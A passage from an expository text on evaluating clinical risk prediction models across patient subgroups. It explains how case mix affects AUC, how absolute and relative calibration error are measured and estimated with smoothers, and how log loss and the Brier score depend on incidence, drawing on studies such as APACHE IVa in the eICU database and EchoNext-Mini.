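Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*. They tested APACHE IVa, a version of the score, on 122,919 eICU admissions. They divided the actual number of deaths by the predicted number, so a value of 1 means the predicted total was correct.

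| | AUC | Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| White | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The score overestimated mortality in every group, and most for Black patients. It predicted about 149 deaths for every 100 that occurred among Black patients, and about 132 for every 100 among White patients. An evaluator who looked only at AUC would have concluded that the score worked slightly better for Black patients.

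Calibration was worse for Black patients in both analyses, but the two differ on how bad it was overall. Flores and colleagues call calibration in the full database "quite good", whereas Sarkar and colleagues counted 14,097 predicted deaths and 10,562 actual ones. This may be partly because Flores and colleagues measured only errors that would affect decisions within a limited range of thresholds.

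Sarkar and colleagues point out that a unit with mostly Black patients would appear to save more lives than expected, because the score overpredicts deaths among Black patients. They also worry about proposals to use severity scores to ration ventilators, since a doctor might withhold treatment from a patient whose risk the score overestimates.

### Why AUC falls within age bands

AUC has another peculiarity when the evaluator defines subgroups by one of the model's inputs. Age is the most important case, because nearly every clinical risk model includes it.

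A model that predicts death from age alone might have an AUC of 0.75 across all adults, since most people who die are old. Within each one-year age band, its AUC would be close to 0.5, because patients of nearly the same age have almost the same predicted risk and the model can hardly rank them. The predictions are the same in both evaluations and may even be perfectly calibrated.

Real models have other inputs, so their AUC falls less in narrow bands and stays above 0.5. A subgroup of patients with similar risks is harder to rank than one that mixes very healthy and very sick patients. Clinical statisticians call this an effect of case mix, the range of patients in the data.

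Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured the effect in a simulation. They fitted a one-predictor model in an artificial population, where its AUC was 0.92. They then applied the model to a second population in which the predictor had the same relationship to the outcome but varied 25% less from patient to patient. The AUC dropped to 0.88, although the model was as correct as before.

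The effect can also hide a real fault in a model. In another simulation, the predictor varied 50% more in the second population but had a weaker relationship to the outcome, so the model's predictions were wrong there. The AUC remained at 0.92 because the wider range of patients offset the effect of the weaker relationship.

To separate the two causes, Nieboer and colleagues use what they call the model-based c-statistic, the AUC that a group of patients would have if all their predicted risks were correct. The evaluator calculates it in three steps:

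1. Take each patient's predicted risk as the truth and draw an artificial outcome from it, so that a patient at 0.2 has the event with a probability of 20%.
2. Compute the AUC using the artificial outcomes.
3. Repeat at least 100 times and average the results.

If the real AUC is close to this benchmark, a low AUC reflects the mix of patients. If the real AUC is well below the benchmark, the model is wrong for these patients. In the simulation with the hidden fault, the benchmark was 0.96 and the real AUC was 0.92.

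The researchers also applied a model of death after brain injury to 14 further sets of patients. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it, and 0.68 and 0.69 in two of the further sets. The benchmark for the set with an AUC of 0.68 was 0.69, so the model did about as well there as it could. The benchmark for the other set was 0.77, so the model did considerably worse there than expected from its predictions. Judged by AUC alone, the model would have seemed to work equally well in both sets.

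Studies of real models show how much age can contribute to AUC. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* (2026) evaluated models that use blood tests to detect colorectal cancer. The AUC for men ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 within age groups, and from 0.68 to 0.76 within groups based on the length of time their tests covered. *Development and validation of a risk prediction algorithm for high-risk populations* (2025) compared people of the same age. A model that combined the usual cardiovascular risk factors with a genetic score had a concordance index of only 0.63 in younger men and 0.57 in people aged 60 and over.

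*Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (2019), a review of many tests of three cardiovascular models, found that the c-statistic tended to be higher in studies with a wider spread of ages and lower in studies with a higher average age. The lower c-statistic at higher average ages suggests that older people may be harder to rank for reasons other than the width of their age band.

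### How much of the fall does age explain?

EchoNext-Mini is a neural network that estimates the probability of structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve or a weakened heart muscle. Its inputs are an electrocardiogram, a few measurements taken from it, and the patient's age and sex. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested it on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital who later had a heart ultrasound, which showed whether they had the disease.

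The pooled AUC was 0.790. It was 0.801 for women and 0.778 for men, and it ranged from 0.778 for Hispanic patients to 0.806 for Asian patients. The differences by age were larger:

| Age | Patients | Had the disease | AUC (95% interval) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.91 |
| 65–79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 (0.743–0.758) | 0.84 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 (0.722–0.742) | 0.79 |

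All three AUCs are below the pooled value, as we would expect if age helps the model rank patients from different bands. The table's figures support this. Only 32% of all pairs are from the same band, and the model ranks about 76% of those correctly, so it must rank about 80% of the mixed pairs correctly to reach the pooled AUC of 0.790. Most mixed pairs are easy to rank because the older patient is usually the one with the disease. For example, a patient aged 80 or over has the disease and a patient under 65 does not in about 102 million pairs, compared with only 21 million for the reverse.

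The loss of information from age therefore explains why the AUC in every band is below 0.790. Whether it also explains the fall from 0.773 in the youngest band to 0.732 in the oldest is less clear. The youngest band covers the widest range of ages, 18 to 64, so age should help most there. But the AUC also falls by 0.019 from the middle band to the oldest, even though the middle band covers 15 years and the oldest is probably only a little narrower in practice.

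If age explained the whole fall in AUC from the youngest band to the oldest, a model that used only age would need an AUC of at least 0.66 among patients under 65. This rough estimate assumes that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the disease, and that age and the other inputs contribute independently. Across the entire cohort, a model that used only the three age bands would also have an AUC of 0.66, and there the disease is more than twice as common in the oldest band as in the youngest. Age could be that informative among patients under 65, because structural heart disease is uncommon in young adults, but it more likely explains only part of the fall.

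The calibration slopes also suggest that a narrower range of patients doesn't fully explain the lower AUC. A slope of 1 means the differences between patients' predicted risks are the right size, and a slope below 1 means the model exaggerates them. A narrower range would lower the AUC without changing the slope, as long as the inputs had the same relationship to the disease. Here the slope falls from 0.91 to 0.79, so the model's scores seem to be less informative about heart disease in older patients.

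Otabor and colleagues think a difference in case mix is the more likely explanation. They note that the original EchoNext model shows a similar decline with age, and infer that the decline comes from the prediction task and not from the Boston data. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a task can be harder in older patients for reasons other than a narrow range of risks. Computing the model-based c-statistic in each band would help distinguish the explanations. So would an AUC that counts only pairs of patients within a year or two of the same age, which would remove most of the advantage the youngest band gets from its wide age range.

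AUC can also rise with age. In *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* (2025), the AUC of a model of death in intensive care rose from 0.82 in patients under 50 to 0.88 in those over 65. The model's other inputs may have separated older patients who died from those who survived well enough to outweigh any loss in AUC from splitting patients into age bands. The Stanford mortality model had equal AUCs in its youngest and oldest patients, but this does not show that it is equally good for both, because the bands differ in width and in how much patients' risks vary.

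## Absolute calibration error and how it is estimated

Two models can rank patients about equally well and still lead doctors to treat very different numbers of people. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article in BMC Medicine, describes how two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk performed on 2 million British patients. The AUC was 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would select 110.

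Absolute calibration error (ACE) measures how far a model's probabilities are from the real frequency of the outcome. Evaluators can compute it for each subgroup, and it has the same units as the predicted risk.

### The calibration curve

The calibration curve shows how often the outcome really occurs at each predicted risk. For a subgroup a, it is

c<sub>a</sub>(p) = P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = p, A = a)

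If 14% of the women with a predicted risk of 10% die, the calibration curve c(p) for women equals 14% at p = 10%. Evaluators usually plot the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has c(p) = p for every p, so its curve is the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk.

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016) calls this property "moderate calibration". The stricter standard, strong calibration, requires the predictions to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. *Calibration* describes strong calibration as a utopian goal.

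Errors in different subgroups can cancel out in the calibration curve for all patients, just as they can in an overall average, so evaluators need a separate curve for each subgroup.

### A worked example

ACE is the average distance between the curve and the predictions, taken over the n patients in the subgroup:

ACE(a) = (1/n) Σ |c<sub>a</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) − p<sub>i</sub>|

Suppose half the patients in a subgroup have a predicted risk of 10% and the other half have a predicted risk of 30%. The event occurs in 14% of the first half and 26% of the second. The predictions are off by 4 percentage points in both halves, so the absolute calibration error is 0.04. The average predicted risk and the incidence are both 20%, so a comparison of averages would show no error.

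The table compares this subgroup (A) with three others that have the same predictions but different outcomes.

| | Event rate at predicted 10% | Event rate at predicted 30% | Observed ÷ expected events | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 26% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| B | 14% | 34% | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| C | 6% | 26% | 0.80 | −0.29 | 1.26 | 0.04 |
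| D | 6% | 34% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.55 | 0.04 |

All four subgroups have the same ACE because taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error. But doctors who relied on the model would tend to undertreat patients in subgroup B and overtreat those in subgroup C. An evaluator who reports ACE should therefore also report a measure that shows direction, such as the others in the table.

### Ratio, intercept and slope

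The observed-to-expected ratio, which Sarkar and colleagues used for APACHE IVa, exceeds 1 when the model underestimates risk on average. It detects the errors in subgroups B and C but misses those in A and D, where overestimates and underestimates cancel.

The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression, which describes how the log odds of an event depend on other variables. The log odds, or logit, of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The evaluator fits this equation to the subgroup's outcomes:

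logit c(p) = α + β logit p

As in the evaluation of EchoNext-Mini, a slope β below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. The slope is 0.57 in subgroup A. It is 1.55 in subgroup D, which means that the predictions there are too close together.

The calibration intercept is the value of α when the evaluator fixes β at 1. It is positive when the model underestimates risk on average and negative when it overestimates. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of a dementia risk score, points out that this intercept is zero exactly when the average predicted risk equals the incidence. The intercept therefore misses the same errors as the observed-to-expected ratio.

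Some evaluators estimate α and β together, which changes the meaning of α. In subgroup A, fitting both gives an α of −0.56. A reader could mistake this for serious overestimation, although the average prediction is exactly right. Evaluators should report whether they estimated α and β together.

Two calibration measures can also confuse readers by having opposite signs for the same error. *ITU-DESC* reports a mean calibration difference of −0.003 percentage points and an intercept of +0.001 for the same predictions. Both indicate a tiny underestimate of risk, because the difference is predicted minus observed risk.

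*Calibration* describes a model of coronary artery disease that was miscalibrated by both measures when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients with chest pain in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the model overestimated risk on average, and the slope was 0.63, so its predictions were too extreme. The intercept error is large. On its own, it would mean that a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 26%.

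### Binned calibration error

Machine learning researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE), which approximates the curve with groups of patients:

1. Divide the patients into bins by predicted risk, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. In each bin, find the absolute difference between the average predicted risk and the share of patients who had the event.
3. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of patients.

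The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the evaluator puts the bin boundaries. Subgroup A has an ECE of 0.04 with a boundary at 20%, but an ECE of zero with a single bin from 0 to 50%, because the two errors cancel inside that bin.

Bins of equal width work badly for rare outcomes. If nearly all patients have predicted risks below 10%, they fall into the first of ten bins, and ECE does little more than compare the average predicted risk with the overall observed rate. Bins with equal numbers of patients avoid this. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, used 100 bins because fitting a smooth curve to its data took too much computing time.

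ECE software can also hide errors by grouping patients by the probability of their most likely outcome. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that the most common form of calibration for models with several possible outcomes considers only the outcome with the highest predicted probability. Applied to a yes-or-no outcome, this puts a patient with a 10% predicted risk of death in the same bin as one with a 90% risk, because survival for the first and death for the second both have a predicted probability of 90%. If the model underestimates both risks of death by 4 points, it overestimates the first patient's chance of survival and underestimates the second patient's chance of death, so the errors cancel out. Evaluators of clinical models should instead bin patients by their predicted risk of the event.

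### The typical error and the largest error

Austin and Steyerberg avoided bins by using a smooth calibration curve in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (2019). Their ICI is the average distance between this curve and the diagonal, weighted by how common each predicted risk is. In a test set, this weighting amounts to averaging over patients, so the ICI is an ACE computed with a flexible smoother.

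An average error can be small even when a few patients have large errors. Austin and Steyerberg therefore also defined E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the patients' absolute errors. They compared these with Frank Harrell's older measure, Emax, the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal.

They trained four models to predict death within 30 days, using data from 9,298 heart-attack patients, and tested them on 6,932 later ones. Two of the models were logistic regressions, one with splines (flexible curves) for inputs such as age. The others were a random forest and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees.

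| | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

The random forest has the best Emax and the worst value on every other measure. The logistic regressions' largest errors were at high predicted risks, which few patients had. Emax gives full weight to such errors even if they affect only a handful of people. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.083 to 0.452 for the first logistic regression, and would be nearly useless in a small subgroup.

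Austin and Steyerberg also applied the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a traditional test of model fit. It rejected all four models, including the one with an average error of only 1.3 percentage points. With enough patients, such tests reject almost any model, and in a small subgroup they may miss a serious fault. ACE estimates the size of the error, but Austin and Steyerberg do not think there is a universal threshold for an acceptable value. They designed the ICI mainly for comparing models.

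### Estimating the curve

The evaluator does not know c(p) and has to estimate it from the test set. The average distance between each patient's predicted risk and actual outcome can't replace this estimate, because it does not measure calibration. If a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, the distance is 0.8 for the 20% who have the event and 0.2 for the rest, so the average distance is 0.32.

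The usual procedure for one subgroup has four steps:

1. Take the predicted risks and outcomes of the subgroup's patients in the test set.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the predicted risk alone. This gives an estimated curve, ĉ(p).
3. Read off ĉ(p) at each patient's predicted risk.
4. Average |ĉ(p) − p| over the patients.

The regression in step 2 only estimates how often the event occurs at each predicted risk and does not change the risk model.

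The simplest way to estimate the calibration curve is a logistic regression of the outcome on logit p, which estimates the intercept α and the calibration slope β together. It has only two parameters, so it is fairly stable in small subgroups. If α is 0 and β is 1, the estimated curve is the diagonal and the ACE is zero.

But two parameters cannot describe a curve that bends back and forth. Suppose a third of a subgroup's patients have a predicted risk of 10%, a third have 20% and a third have 30%, and the event occurs in 12.4%, 14.0% and 33.6% of them. The true ACE is 0.04. But logistic regression on logit p gives an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1, so the estimated ACE is zero, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Austin and Steyerberg point out that a model can have a perfect intercept and slope while its calibration curve departs from the diagonal.

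### The problem with log p

In the Stanford evaluation, Pfohl and colleagues used logistic regression on the logarithm of the predicted risk, log p, instead of its logit. The fitted curve then has the form

logit c(p) = α + β log p

This curve cannot match a perfectly calibrated model exactly. Perfect calibration requires logit c(p) = logit p, and

logit p = log p − log(1 − p)

The regression omits the term −log(1 − p). This hardly matters at low risks, since the term is only 0.02 when p is 2%. But the term grows to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%, and no choice of α and β can compensate for its absence across the whole range.

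The regression on log p can give a nonzero ACE even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the test set is unlimited. If a third of the patients have a risk of 1%, a third have 5% and a third have 10%, the ACE is about 0.0005, which is negligible for most purposes. If the risks are instead 10%, 50% and 90%, the best-fitting curve estimates them as about 7%, 61% and 82%, and the ACE is 0.071.

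Using log p is therefore less of a concern for general hospital patients, about 2% of whom died at Stanford, than for intensive care patients, whose risks are often much higher. Logit p avoids the problem and needs no extra parameters. Neither version works for a predicted risk of exactly 0, which some random forests produce, so evaluators have to replace such predictions with a very small number.

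### Flexible smoothers

Flexible methods let the data determine the shape of the curve. Three are common in clinical research:

- LOESS estimates the curve one point at a time. To find its value at 20%, it takes the patients whose predicted risks are closest to 20% and gives the nearest ones the most weight. It fits a straight line or a parabola to their outcomes and reads off the value at 20%.
- Restricted cubic splines join several cubic curves smoothly at points called knots, and use straight lines at both ends. Austin and Steyerberg used three or four knots inside a logistic regression.
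- A generalized additive model (GAM) also fits a flexible curve, but penalizes bending. The data determine the strength of the penalty.

Each method has a setting that controls how closely the curve follows the data. For LOESS, this is the share of patients used at each point. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) explains that a small share can produce a noisy curve, while a large one can hide errors that affect only a narrow range of risks. Its example uses 10% of the data at each point and produces wiggly curves.

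Small subgroups make this trade-off worse. Suppose a subgroup has 1,000 patients, all with risks near 5%. With a share of 10%, LOESS uses 100 patients at each point, of whom about five have the event. Ignoring the weights, the standard error of the estimated risk is about 2.2 percentage points, nearly half the risk. With a share of 75%, it is about 0.8 points, but LOESS can't detect an error confined to a small part of the range.

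### Choosing a smoother

In a large test set, the choice among flexible smoothers may matter little. Austin and Steyerberg estimated the curves for their heart-attack models with two versions of LOESS and with splines. For the first logistic regression, the three methods gave ICIs of 0.014, 0.013 and 0.013, but Emax varied more, at 0.238, 0.158 and 0.193.

The choice matters more in smaller samples. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) simulated test sets of 250 to 4,000 patients to compare each estimated integrated calibration index (ICI) with the true value.

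| | Average estimate when the true ICI was 0 | Average distance from the true ICI for miscalibrated models |
|---|---|---|
| LOESS | 0.0245 | 0.0127 |
| Splines | 0.0230 | 0.0132 |
| GAM | 0.0184 | 0.0109 |

The estimates in the first column are above zero because any random variation in the curve counts as error. This bias tends to be largest in small subgroups. The GAM did best on both measures, but this is limited evidence for choosing it, though useful, because the true curves in these simulations were smooth and roughly half the patients or more had the event, far more than in most clinical data.

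According to *Calibration*, reporting only the intercept and slope is defensible when a subgroup has too few patients for a reliable curve. An ACE can still be computed for such a subgroup from logistic regression on logit p, but it adds little because it depends only on α, β and the predicted risks.

Evaluators should choose the smoother and its settings before looking at the results, and use the same ones for every subgroup. Otherwise a difference in ACE between two subgroups could come from the method. A histogram of predicted risks plotted below each curve shows how many patients each part of the curve represents.

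### Squared errors and low risks

Yadlowsky, Basu and Tian (2019), in *A Calibration Metric for Risk Scores with Survival Data*, proposed a related measure in the same year as the ICI. It averages the squared distance between prediction and curve, multiplied by a weight w(p) that the evaluator chooses:

θ = E[w(p) (p − c(p))²]

Yadlowsky and colleagues' reason for including the weight also applies to ACE. Without it, predicting 1% when the true risk is 5% counts the same as predicting 50% when the true risk is 54%, although the true risk is five times the prediction in the first case and only 1.08 times in the second. They therefore suggest weights that express each error as a percentage of the predicted risk p, or of 1 − p when p is above 50%. They ignore predictions very close to 0 or 1, where the weights would become enormous.

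They applied this version to the pooled cohort equations, which American doctors use to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. After refitting the equations on part of the data and testing them on the rest, they estimated θ at 0.026, equivalent to a typical error of about 16% of the predicted risk. For the older Framingham score it was 0.163, or about 40%. They also looked at Black and white women and men separately. For the pooled cohort equations in Black women, the 95% interval ran from −0.122 to 0.170, which is compatible with no error or with a typical error of 41%. (The estimate can be negative because the method multiplies p − ĉ(p) by p − Y instead of squaring the first term.)

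ACE has no such weights, so it is hard to interpret without the incidence. Among the Stanford patients aged 18 to 29, 0.69% died in hospital. A model that gave all of them a risk of zero would have an ACE of 0.0069. In patients aged 75 to 89, where 4.08% died, a model would have the same ACE if it underestimated every risk by 17%. The first model is useless, but the second may still be of some use. Evaluators can show how large the error is relative to the risk by reporting each subgroup's ACE next to its incidence.

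The name ACE also has two meanings. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used it for the average squared distance between the curve and the predictions. "Absolute" there means that the measure compares a model's calibration with perfect calibration, rather than comparing one group with another. In their later Stanford evaluation, Pfohl and colleagues switched to the absolute distance and described this version as identical to the ICI except for the smoother. Subgroup A has an ACE of 0.0016 under the 2020 definition and 0.04 under the later one, so readers need to check the formula before comparing papers. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calling the squared version the "local calibration score".

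The 2020 paper also defines a signed version, the average of ĉ(p) − p, which is positive when the model underestimates risk on average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this version. If the curve comes from an ordinary logistic regression, the signed version equals the incidence minus the average predicted risk, so it adds no information beyond those two numbers.

### Relative calibration error

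ACE compares a subgroup's curve with the diagonal. The relative calibration error (RCE), which Pfohl and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper, compares it with the curve for the whole population:

RCE(a) = average over patients in a of (ĉ<sub>a</sub>(p) − ĉ(p))²

RCE instead measures whether a given predicted risk corresponds to the same actual risk in the subgroup as in the population. This matters when doctors apply one threshold to everybody. If a model predicts twice every patient's actual risk, each subgroup can have a large ACE but an RCE of zero. A hospital could then use the same correction for all patients.

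A high RCE for a subgroup does not show that the model is wrong for that subgroup. Suppose a subgroup makes up 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%. The event occurs in 10% of these patients and in 15% of the others, so the predictions are accurate only for the subgroup. The population curve is at 14.5%, which is 4.5 points from the subgroup's curve but only 0.5 points from the curve for the other patients. After squaring, the subgroup's relative error is 81 times that of the other patients.

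This happens because the larger group mostly determines the population curve. RCE therefore tends to be higher for minority groups whenever the curves differ, regardless of which group's predictions are worse. Comparing each subgroup with all patients outside it would remove the asymmetry, since the distance would be 5 points in both directions. The evaluator would still need each group's ACE to tell which group's predictions are wrong.

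## Log loss and its dependence on how common the outcome is

Log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, depends on both calibration and how well a model separates patients who have the event from those who do not. AUC measures only separation, and ACE measures only calibration. For example, a model that gives everyone in a subgroup that subgroup's incidence has an ACE of zero, but it cannot help a doctor decide whom to treat. Developers usually train logistic regressions and neural networks by minimizing log loss.

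### The loss for three patients

A patient's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is −log p for a patient who had the event and −log(1 − p) for one who did not. The log loss in a subgroup a is the average over its n patients:

Log loss(a) = −(1/n) Σ [Y<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> + (1 − Y<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)]

The logarithm is usually the natural one. Lower values are better, and a model scores zero only if it predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. The last column below shows the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, and the Brier score is the average of these squared differences.

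| Predicted risk of death | Outcome | Probability given to that outcome | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Died | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 10% | Survived | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5% | Died | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 1.11 | 0.32 |

The third patient accounts for 90% of the total log loss. With a predicted risk of 1%, that patient's loss would have been 4.6, and with a predicted risk of exactly 0 it would have been infinite. Software avoids infinite values by replacing 0 with a tiny number, which varies between programs. A death at a predicted risk of 0 adds 9.2 to the total if the replacement is 0.0001, and 34.5 if it is 10<sup>−15</sup>. In a subgroup of 1,000 patients with one such death, the average log loss would differ by 0.025 between these two replacements.

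*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared several prediction methods and found that log loss was much more variable for some of them because of extreme predictions, often from random forests. Log loss and the Brier score led to largely the same conclusions.

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, which means that only the correct probability gives the lowest expected score. If a patient's true risk is 20%, the expected log loss is 0.500 for a prediction of 20%, 0.545 for 10% and 0.526 for 30%. The average absolute distance between prediction and outcome is improper, because for the same patient it is lowest for a prediction of 0. Van Calster and colleagues advise against improper measures because an incorrect model can score better than the correct one.

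### The calibration part and the sharpness part

Log loss can be split into parts that show why it is high or low. This requires two formulas. The entropy of an outcome with incidence r is the loss of a model that predicts r for everyone:

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from predicting p when the event really occurs at rate q:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

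With c(p) as the subgroup's calibration curve, the expected log loss is

H(r) + average of D(c(p), p) − average of D(c(p), r)

The middle term is the calibration part, which is zero if the model is perfectly calibrated. The last term is the sharpness part, which lowers the loss and grows as the event rates at different predicted risks move away from the overall incidence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses these names, while *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* calls the sharpness part "resolution".

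Subgroups A and D from the previous section illustrate the two parts. Both have an incidence of 20% and an ACE of 0.04.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup D |
|---|---|---|
| Event rates at predicted 10% and 30% | 14% and 26% | 6% and 34% |
| Entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Calibration part | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| Sharpness part | −0.011 | −0.066 |
| Log loss | 0.495 | 0.441 |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The model is slightly worse calibrated in subgroup D by this measure, but its loss is lower there because it separates high-risk from low-risk patients much better.

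A hospital can reduce the calibration part of a high loss by recalibrating, which means replacing each predicted risk with the event rate observed at that risk. Recalibration cannot increase sharpness. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* gives the example of a population in which half the people have a true risk of 90% and half have 10%, but the model predicts 50% for everyone. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its log loss is 0.693. Predicting the true risks would lower the loss to 0.325, but that requires a model that can distinguish the two groups.

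Berta and colleagues use recalibration to estimate the parts. For one subgroup, the procedure is:

1. Compute the log loss of the original predictions.
2. Fit a calibration curve to other patients from the same subgroup and use it to correct the predictions.
3. Compute the log loss again. The decrease estimates the calibration part.
4. Subtract the new loss from the entropy to estimate the sharpness part.

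Fitting the calibration curve to the same patients used to measure the loss will overstate the calibration part of the loss, because the curve will also fit chance patterns. In a small subgroup, a curve fitted to other patients may be so noisy that the corrected predictions have a higher loss than the originals.

Both parts have the same units, so they can be compared directly. With a similar split, Flores and colleagues could weigh APACHE IV's sharper predictions for African American patients against its worse calibration for them. AUC and ACE do not allow this comparison.

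### The Brier score

The Brier score splits the same way, with squared distances in place of divergences. The entropy becomes r(1 − r), the calibration part becomes the average of (p − c(p))², and the sharpness part becomes the variance of c(p). For subgroup A, the Brier score is 0.1600 + 0.0016 − 0.0036 = 0.1580. The calibration part is the squared version of ACE that Pfohl and colleagues used in 2020.

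The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat errors at low risks. Predicting 1% when the true risk is 5% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and so does predicting 50% when the true risk is 54%. The first error adds 0.041 to the expected log loss, while the second adds 0.003. Log loss is therefore more sensitive to a model that assigns very low risks to high-risk patients, but it also depends heavily on a few outcomes the model rated very unlikely.

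### Why a common outcome raises the loss

The entropy depends only on the incidence, so two subgroups can have very different losses even if the model performs equally well in both. Suppose a model gives every Stanford patient the death rate of their age band, which is 0.61% at ages 30 to 44 and 4.08% at ages 75 to 89. Within each group, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.5. Its log loss is 0.037 in the younger group and 0.170 in the older. An evaluator who compared these losses would conclude that the model is over four times worse for older patients, although it can't distinguish who will die from who will survive in either group. The ratio between the Brier scores is even larger, at 0.006 and 0.039.

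With a real model, how common the outcome is can affect the loss much more than the model's errors do. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, starts with a patient whose true risk of 10% is predicted correctly. If the model instead predicts 20%, the expected Brier score rises by 0.01. If the true risk is 20% and the model predicts it correctly, the expected score rises by 0.07. The corresponding increases in log loss are 0.037 and 0.175. This explains why Pfohl and colleagues found that the losses of their Stanford mortality model followed the order of incidence across subgroups, with few exceptions, and were almost unrelated to the order of AUC or calibration error.

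Entropy peaks at an incidence of 50%, so a more common outcome does not always mean a higher loss. The three age bands in the EchoNext-Mini study had incidences of 31.7%, 50.9% and 69.5%. Predicting each band's own rate for every patient would give losses of 0.625, 0.693 and 0.615, so the middle band would look worst.

### Subtracting the entropy or dividing by it

One remedy is to subtract each subgroup's entropy from its loss. Pfohl and colleagues call the result the marginal-baselined loss. It equals the calibration part minus the sharpness part, and a negative value means the model does better than predicting the subgroup's incidence for everyone.

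The entropy correction was introduced for training, not for reporting results. Some training methods repeatedly give more weight to the subgroup with the highest loss, which may simply be the one with the highest incidence. Subtracting the entropy corrects for this. Performance fell when these methods were applied to age bands, but it fell least for the version with the correction.

Another remedy is to divide by the entropy, which gives a skill score:

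Skill = 1 − log loss / H(r)

A skill score of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the incidence for every patient, and 1 means that it predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. Statisticians call the log loss version McFadden's R-squared and the Brier score version the scaled Brier score, or Brier skill score.

The two remedies can disagree about which subgroup has the better result. The model losses in this table are invented.

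| | Ages 30–44 | Ages 75–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the model | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| Entropy | 0.037 | 0.170 |
| Loss minus entropy | −0.007 | −0.020 |
| Skill score | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Compared with predicting the group's incidence for every patient, the model reduces the average loss by more in the older group but removes a larger share of the uncertainty in the younger one. The difference in loss can be larger in groups with more uncertainty to remove. Perfect predictions would give a difference of −0.037 in the younger group and −0.170 in the older group. The skill score has a maximum of 1 in both groups, so it is better for a table of subgroups, but it also has limits.

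Even a correct model can rarely reach a skill score of 1. Hoessly fitted models of osteoporosis and smoking to an American health survey, then simulated outcomes using the models' probabilities as the true risks, so those probabilities were exactly right. Their Brier scores were still only slightly lower than those from predicting the incidence for everyone, by 0.011 for osteoporosis, which 7% of people had, and by 0.026 for smoking, which 26.3% did. These are skill scores of about 0.17 and 0.13. A low skill score may therefore mean that the outcome is hard to predict from the recorded data, even when the model uses them well.

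The best achievable score also varies between groups with the same incidence. The journal version of the paper, by Hoessly (2026), compares three populations with an incidence of 50%, using a model that predicts every person's risk correctly. If everybody has a risk of 50%, the model has a log loss of 0.693 and a skill score of 0. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the log loss is 0.500 and the skill score is 0.28. If half the people are certain to have the event and the other half are certain not to, the log loss is 0 and the skill score is 1. The same case-mix problem affects AUC, and correcting for incidence does not address it.

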